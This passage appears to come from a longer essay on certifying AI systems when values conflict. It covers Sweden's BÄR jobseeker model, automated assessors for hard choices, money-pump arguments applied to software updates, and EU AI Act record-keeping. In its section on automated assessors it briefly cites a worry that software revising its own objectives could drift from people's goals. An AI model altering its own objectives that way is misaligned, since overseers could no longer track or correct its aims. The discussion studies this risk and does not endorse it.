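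These conditions don't determine how many votes each group gets. If ward nurses prefer A and former patients prefer C, a committee of ten nurses and five patients will probably choose A, and one of five nurses and ten patients will probably choose C. Whoever appoints the committee may therefore decide the result. Rawls's idea also applies only if there is no independently right answer. If one version is better and nobody knows which, a fair vote is still defensible, but it can pick the worse one. Because a vote's fairness doesn't make its result correct, the vote should cover only versions that have already met the minimum levels.

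De Fine Licht cites studies in which citizens accepted AI in public services more readily when it only advised officials and when people could appeal. This is a practical argument for both conditions, though people can also accept bad decisions.

### The Swedish employment service

De Fine Licht applies the whole framework to software called BÄR at Sweden's Public Employment Service. BÄR estimates how likely jobseekers are to find work and sorts them into three groups. Those near the job market need little support, those far from it need more intensive help, and those in between can join a programme called Prepare and Match. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but they are told to follow the software in most cases.

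The agency uses a neural network, whose reasoning is difficult to follow. Its predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a linear model, which is easier to explain because it adds up weighted factors. The agency makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions a year, and the 2-point difference means 2,000 more correct predictions in every 100,000.

The loss of readability is serious under Swedish law because authorities have to justify decisions about individuals by citing specific rules, which is difficult for a caseworker who can't tell why the software put someone in a group. De Fine Licht describes conflicts between accuracy and explainability, between efficiency and legality, and between accuracy and democratic openness. Measures of fairness also conflict with each other, because immigrants, disabled people and residents of poor areas have lower re-employment rates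 than others.

The framework has eight steps:

| Step | Result or proposal in the Swedish case |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the values | Accuracy, reliable confidence estimates, explainability, intelligibility and fairness, plus the Swedish state's six core values, which include legality, democracy and efficiency |
| 2. Classify the conflicts | Some conflicts are between values that the agency has a duty to uphold, so it can't simply drop one |
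| 3. Eliminate inferior systems | Neither model dominates. The network is better on every reading of "accuracy", and the linear model on every reading of "legal justification" |
| 4. Improve the technology | A tool for explaining the network gave unstable and possibly misleading explanations. A readable model built from a decision tree and six linear models reached 74% |
| 5. Deliberate | Proposal for a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, unions, employers and experts |
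| 6. Vote and implement | Proposal to choose by vote, publish the reasons and monitor the results |
| 7. Allow appeals | Proposal to let jobseekers contest a decision before a different official |
| 8. Enforce | Proposal for oversight bodies and audits |

At step 3, de Fine Licht suggests that the network appears inferior once legality and democracy count, because its 2-point lead in accuracy doesn't compensate for its failings, but adds that this isn't clear-cut. This judgment goes beyond what maximality can show. It weighs accuracy against legal justification, which the elimination steps were supposed to avoid.

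Step 4 did more to settle the choice. The 74% model is more accurate than the network and easier to explain, so it dominates the network on these two criteria. The agency would not have needed a committee to choose between them unless the network did better on another criterion, such as fairness, for which de Fine Licht gives no figures. Under the framework, agencies eliminate systems in step 3 before they look for better designs in step 4, so they should repeat step 3 afterwards.

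De Fine Licht hesitates to draw this conclusion. The Swedish government had told agencies to adopt AI, and simple models may not count as AI, so there "could still be compelling reasons" to use the less accurate network. This argument is weak because a jobseeker who wrongly misses out on support gains nothing from the agency's use of a model that counts as AI. De Fine Licht later says that a proper application of the framework might have favoured the 74% model.

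The agency had none of the procedures in steps 5 to 8 when it first used BÄR, so the case doesn't test whether they work. A committee would still have to decide, for example, which measure of fairness to use and how uncertain a prediction must be before a person reviews it.

The comparison with earlier practice is also unresolved. De Fine Licht reports that caseworkers' traditional methods were 10% accurate at predicting long-term unemployment. That was a narrower task, so the figure can't be compared directly with 68%. Denmark's employment service found that the best predictor was the jobseeker's own estimate of how long they would be out of work. An agency can get that estimate by asking, and caseworkers can easily explain it.

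### Who should decide

The provider knows the product best but has a financial interest in the answer. This matters more when deciding whether A should replace the charts, because the provider makes no sale if the charts stay, than when choosing between A and C, which have both passed. An assessor has seen the evidence and can compare many products. But the developer often pays the assessor, who has no mandate to decide how much privacy patients should give up for safety.

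A regulator or legislature can claim that mandate, but it works slowly and can't study every product. The people affected have the most at stake, but they are hard to identify. Nobody knows who next year's emergency patients will be, and the former patients whose records the developer used have different interests from theirs. De Fine Licht wants a balance between people who use a public service, contribute to it and work in it, but those who volunteer for a committee may not be typical of their group.

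These weaknesses are a reason to divide the decision. The regulator can set the minimum levels and say whether a new system must be better than current practice or only no worse. The assessor can check the evidence and remove dominated versions. A hospital's board, together with patients and staff, can then choose among the remaining versions. The board may be tempted by a low price, but the minimum levels limit the harm this can do.

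### Automated assessors

A certifier could use software to help compare the versions and recommend a result, but several philosophers doubt that it could handle a hard comparison. Goodman argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an option to one number. One number is always greater than, less than or equal to another, so the numbers can't represent two options as on a par. Goodman concludes that AI cannot, and should not, resolve hard choices.

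Goodman's main example is the choice between definitions of fairness. Since several definitions can't all be satisfied at once, Goodman takes them to be on a par and argues that only people can commit to one. But definitions can conflict without being on a par. On the hospital's wards, equal miss rates conflict with equal alert rates, and equal alert rates are clearly the wrong measure.

Wang objects that neither weighted totals nor Pareto frontiers can identify a hard comparison, and this objection applies to automated assessors too. In the 2026 version of the argument, Wang adds that signs of hesitation in a model do not solve the problem, because a model that gives two options a 50% probability each may be uncertain, or the options may be equally good.

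Language models complicate the argument because they can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that they are predicting text rather than weighing the options. Even if that is right, it matters little to a certifier, who needs the model to flag hard comparisons correctly and can leave the weighing to people. Wang's practical objection is stronger. Records of choices look the same whether a person already preferred the option they picked, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by deliberating. Training a model on expert labels would avoid this problem, but a small group of experts would not represent the public.

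Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that parity is almost impossible to infer from behaviour and suggests looking for structural signs instead. Software could flag a choice when the values differ in kind, neither option dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well. The first two signs are not enough by themselves, because they would also flag an easy choice, such as the one between A and a version that had slightly clearer alerts but missed forty emergencies per 1,000 patients.

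Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same version highest, the system recommends that version. If the models score different versions highest, it reports a hard choice. This works like the panel's weight set, so the system would report a hard choice between A and C, even after a small improvement to A.

The ensemble also addresses Laitinen and Sahlgren's concern that software would need training data on pairs of options because parity is not transitive. For 100 versions, that would mean 4,950 pairs. The ensemble needs only each version's own results and the list of weights.

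Wang has not tested the proposal, and people would still have to choose the weights. Neither an ensemble nor the weight set can show why a comparison is hard, but a human panel can't either, so this is not a reason to prefer people. The ensemble also casts doubt on Chang's claim, reported by Cherwell, that AI needs a fundamental change of architecture to recognise hard choices, because several sets of weights may be enough for a scoring system.

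Chang wants software that has identified a hard choice to "halt its processing and await human input", as quoted by Wang. Chang's team is building simplified models of such a system in what Oxford's Faculty of Law describes as a relatively modest one-year project. Wang objects that a self-driving car can't stop to consult someone at every hard choice, and that people have long relied on ordinary software that never identified hard choices. The first objection has little force in certification, where a panel can take weeks to decide. The second is less convincing when the software's recommendation could determine what a whole hospital uses, as with A and C.

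The alternatives to referral are to let the software pick at random or revise its own objectives until it prefers one option. Wang warns that revising objectives could make a system's goals harder to track and less likely to match people's. It would also be unfair in certification, because a system that changed its weights between products would hold developers to different standards.

A weakness of referral is that people may simply approve whatever the software suggests. Sweden's caseworkers formally had the final say but had little freedom to overrule BÄR. An automated assessor that refers A and C to the panel should therefore show the results and the weights on which its models disagree, without recommending either version. Villiger acknowledges that a language model can help people commit by prompting them to reflect, provided they adopt a reason as their own and don't just accept the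 model's answer. Panel members could use one to draft the best case for each version, then write the reasons for their decision themselves.

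## Recording the judgment and keeping it consistent across versions

Developers keep changing software after it passes, so a panel that finds neither A nor C better may face the same comparison several times. Suppose it certifies C. A year later the developer asks to replace C with A, and the panel agrees because A is not worse. The year after that, the developer asks to replace A with C−, a cheaper build of C:

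| Version | Missed emergencies per 1,000 | Gap between groups (points) | Attacker's gain (points) | Alerts explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, certified first | 7 | 4 | 3 | 85% |
| A, first update | 4 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| C−, second update | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | 80% |

On the panel's weight set, C− scores higher than A when safety has a weight of 0.5 and lower when it has a weight of 0.8, so C− is not worse than A either. If the panel approves C−, the hospital will have software that C dominates. The panel could defend each approval separately, but together they raise the attacker's gain by half a point and lower the share of alerts explained by 5 points, with no benefit to patients.

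The developer could repeat the cycle, weakening C by the same amount each time. The fourth weakened version would have an attacker's gain of 5 points and 65% of alerts explained, and still wouldn't be worse than A. The fifth would be worse than A under every weighting in the set, so the decline would stop there. But if the developer also weakened A, only the minimum levels would stop the decline.

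### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, after which the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such series to argue that a rational agent must rank any two options as better, worse or equally good. The simplest series follows the same pattern as the hospital's updates, from C to A and then from A to C−. Gustafsson concedes that the agent need not accept the second trade, and an agent that stops at A has not clearly lost anything. So he constructs a longer series in which an agent that avoids pointless risks of a later loss ends up paying at the first step. If the argument works, the panel is irrational to leave A and C unranked, however carefully it has compared them.

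The argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, so once A has replaced C, it no longer matters that the hospital used to have C. Other writers reject the conclusion. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows agents must either rank all their options or accept sure losses. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule that lets an agent leave options unranked and still avoid such losses, by choosing among whole plans instead of deciding one trade at a time.

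Unlike Gustafsson's agent, who knows the whole series from the start, a certification panel doesn't know which updates are coming, so it can't rely on planning. But the developer still has C and can reinstall it, an option the agent lacks, so the panel can compare C− with C as well as with A. The loss occurs only if the panel compares each update solely with the version it replaces.

### Keeping to an earlier choice

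Resolute choice means keeping to a plan even when you might decide differently if you chose again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Michael Bratman's view that it is rational to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and applies this to an example of John Broome's. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better than the other. If Abraham sets out and then turns back at the foot of the mountain, he saves Isaac but has damaged his son's trust, which is worse than never having left. Someone who took plans seriously would avoid this by choosing at the start and keeping to that choice.

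Gustafsson objects that adopting a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. If C were no longer available, C− would be no worse than A, and refusing C− because C was once available would help nobody. That seems right when C became unavailable through no fault of the developer. The objection is less convincing when the developer withdrew C, because a developer who knows the panel ignores withdrawn versions can withdraw C to get C− approved.

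According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's own answer is that someone who chooses a career in law over one in music has also chosen law over any less successful career in music. They may change their mind later, but they must disown the first choice. On this view, when the panel lets A replace C, it also decides against going back to anything worse than C. It could approve C− only by admitting that the switch to A was a mistake.

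The same encyclopedia describes Hsieh's reply that careers succeed only if people stay in them, so the reasons for choosing a career are also reasons against constantly switching. Software on a ward is similar up to a point, since nurses who have learned to read C's alerts would have to learn to read A's. If the panel takes this retraining into account, A may be worse than C as a replacement even though it would not have been worse as a first purchase.

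In one of her two approaches to repeated choice, Chrisoula Andreou argues that people should form complete preferences over the options they actually face, even incommensurable ones (*Incommensurable alternatives and rational choice*, 2005). A panel that followed this advice would have to prefer C to A, prefer A to C, or be indifferent. This suits a health authority buying one system, but it is too strict for a certifier, which would then refuse A if it preferred C, even though A does not have to be better than C to be certified.

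Andreou's later work deals with losses that build up in small steps. The standard example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up pays $10,000 and adds too little current to feel, but the person can never permanently return to a lower setting, and the high settings are agonizing. According to Thoma, Andreou's solution is to evaluate the whole series of steps and require that, barring unexpected developments, a person not end up in a worse category of outcome than they could have reached. Thoma notes that this differs from the view of many decision theorists, who think rationality constrains an agent only at a single moment.

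C and C− would probably fall into the same category, so Andreou's principle would not stop the panel from approving C−. The principle is more useful against a long series of updates that are each too small to measure. The panel would need about 77,000 guesses for each version to tell an attacker's gain of 3 points from one of 3.5 in separate tests. Six updates that each added half a point would double the gain to 6 points, and the panel might not detect any of them by comparing each version with the last.

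### A rule for updates

These replies suggest the following rule:

1. **Compare the update with every version the panel has certified for the same purpose**, using the latest results for each. Refuse it if any of them dominates it, or scores higher under every weighting in the weight set.
2. **Ignore an earlier version only if the developer cannot restore it** and did not cause this. A supplier may have closed, for example.
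3. **Measure small changes from the first certified version**, and set a limit on the total decline that no single update has to explain.
4. **Otherwise approve the update if it meets the minimum levels**, after counting the cost of switching, and add it to the list.

The panel would approve the change from C to A, then refuse C− and invite the developer to restore C. No version the panel approves can be worse than one it approved before, except where step 2 applies. The rule still allows new trade-offs. The compromise version F, which misses 5.6 emergencies per 1,000 patients, would pass because neither A nor C beats it under every weighting.

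Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system triggers a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing C with A would surely qualify, since it changes the results on all four criteria. A series of small updates might not, because the provider could argue each time that compliance is unaffected.

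The definition does not mention earlier versions, and C− meets every minimum level. But C has a smaller leak with no more missed emergencies and no wider gap, so a smaller leak is technically feasible, and the developer can't defend C− under Article 9 as a balance between requirements. The panel can also use the exception for planned changes. If the first assessment allows yearly retraining only while the attacker's gain stays within 1 point of C's original 3, a retrained version with a gain of 4.5 falls outside the plan.

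### Different verdicts on similar systems

Suppose two panels compare similar warning systems with paper charts, and each finds neither practice better. One panel approves its system and the other refuses. They may differ only because the first required the system to be "no worse than present practice" and the second required it to be "better". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes several sources of such variation, including uncertainty about what the legal duties mean and how to put them into practice. A regulator can remove much of this variation by publishing definitions and tests.

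Two panels may still reach different verdicts when they apply the same rule, such as a requirement that a system's benefits justify its risks. On Rabinowicz's account, both verdicts can be reasonable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want regular reviews of consistency between certifiers, and a reviewer needs some way to tell a reasonable difference from a mistake.

For systems with the same purpose and equally good evidence, an approval extends to every system that dominates the approved one, and a refusal extends to every system that the refused one dominates. If one panel approves A and another refuses a rival that misses the same number of emergencies and has the same gap, but has an attacker's gain of 5 points instead of 6 and 50% of alerts explained instead of 45%, one of the verdicts must be wrong, whichever theory of hard comparisons is right. If the rival instead missed 3 emergencies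 and had an attacker's gain of 7 points, the approval of A would not settle its case.

Precedent could also guide panels in cases that dominance leaves open. Normally, one reason to follow an earlier decision is that a careful panel probably reached the right answer. That reason doesn't apply if the first panel could properly have decided either way. Fairness is still a reason to follow it, since developers should not get different results because they applied to different offices. Another is that developers build products to fit earlier decisions. Gustafsson's objection to following a plan for its own sake has less force here, since other people have relied on the decision.

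Andersson and Herlitz observe in *Value Incommensurability* that accepting incommensurability makes room for other criteria, such as fit with one's previous choices. This suggests a modest role for precedent. A later panel should follow the first decision when the merits leave the matter open, and depart from it when new evidence or a better design gives a reason to. If panels never departed from precedent, an accident such as which developer applied first could fix the standard for everyone. The regulator could review these decisions every five years, in step with notified bodies' certificates, and turn the ones it agrees with into published rules.

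### One grade or separate results

A certificate can show one overall grade or a result for each requirement. Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour tiered certification and cite LEED, the building rating system, which awards partial credit for energy, water, materials and other qualities, and certifies buildings at four levels. They say non-experts can follow these levels and act on them. Of the ten AI governance schemes they compare, they rate only the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label as strong at signalling to the market.

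Partial credit lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, so a tier can hide a serious weakness. With the panel's original weights and ranges, a label that gave silver to every total of 0.5 or more would put A, C and D in the same tier, even though D fails the privacy limit. It would also hide the decline from C to C−, which scores 0.503 and would still get silver.

The EU's energy label for washing machines combines the two formats, with a letter for energy efficiency and separate figures for water use and noise. An AI certificate could similarly print "pass" in large type with the four results below. Four figures are harder to read than one tier, and a buyer might look only at the word "pass", or act on the label without understanding it. Before choosing a format, the certifier should show hospital buyers each design and ask them which system leaks more and which misses more emergencies.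 If buyers misread the figures, plain sentences such as "clinicians could explain 85 of 100 alerts" may work better.

### What to put in the record

The certificate can be short if a fuller record supports it. The AI Act already requires much of that record, including technical documentation in which the provider describes relevant changes over the system's lifetime and any trade-offs made in meeting the requirements (Annex IV). Buscemi and colleagues offer a useful way to organise the evidence, separating tests of how a system behaves from controls, such as documented procedures, and noting whether each check concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. For example, the attacker's gain comes from a test of the model, and the share of alerts explained from a test of the final product. A policy on handling patient records is a control, so it can't replace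 either result.

The record also needs to include the versions the panel rejected, with their figures, because a later assessor can't otherwise tell that E was a worse version of C. Developers may resist this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations reveals weaknesses that competitors and plaintiffs can use, a risk it could avoid by saying little. The certifier can reduce the problem by requiring the same information from every developer and sharing the figures for rejected versions only with assessors and authorities.

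An entry for the first certification of C could look like this, with some invented details added:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warning staff of emergencies on adult wards that now use paper charts |
| Results for C, with 95% ranges | 7 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients (5.5 to 8.8); gap of 4 points (0 to 11); attacker's gain of 3 points (2 to 4, for the attack tested); 85% of alerts explained (81% to 88%) |
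| Minimum levels, applied to the measured figures | At most 8 missed emergencies, the rate with paper charts; gap of at most 6 points, attacker's gain of at most 8 points and at least 40% of alerts explained, all set by the panel before testing |
| Other versions | A passed; B failed on fairness; D failed on privacy; C dominates E. Figures attached |
| Weight set | Safety from 0.5 to 0.8, with the rest split 5:4:4 between fairness, privacy and transparency, on ranges of 0 to 40 misses, 0 to 20 points, 0 to 50 points and 0 to 100% |
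| Decision | Certified under the rule "no worse than present practice", by four votes to one. Names and the dissenting opinion attached |
| Reasons | C meets every minimum level. Neither A nor the paper charts are better than C under every weighting. The panel did not rank A and C |
| Reasons to reopen | An update outside the agreed plan; a stronger attack; a ward trial that changes the estimate of patients reached in time; a feasible version that dominates C; five years |

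When the developer later submits C−, an assessor unaware of the earlier decisions can find C's results in this entry and see that C− is worse.
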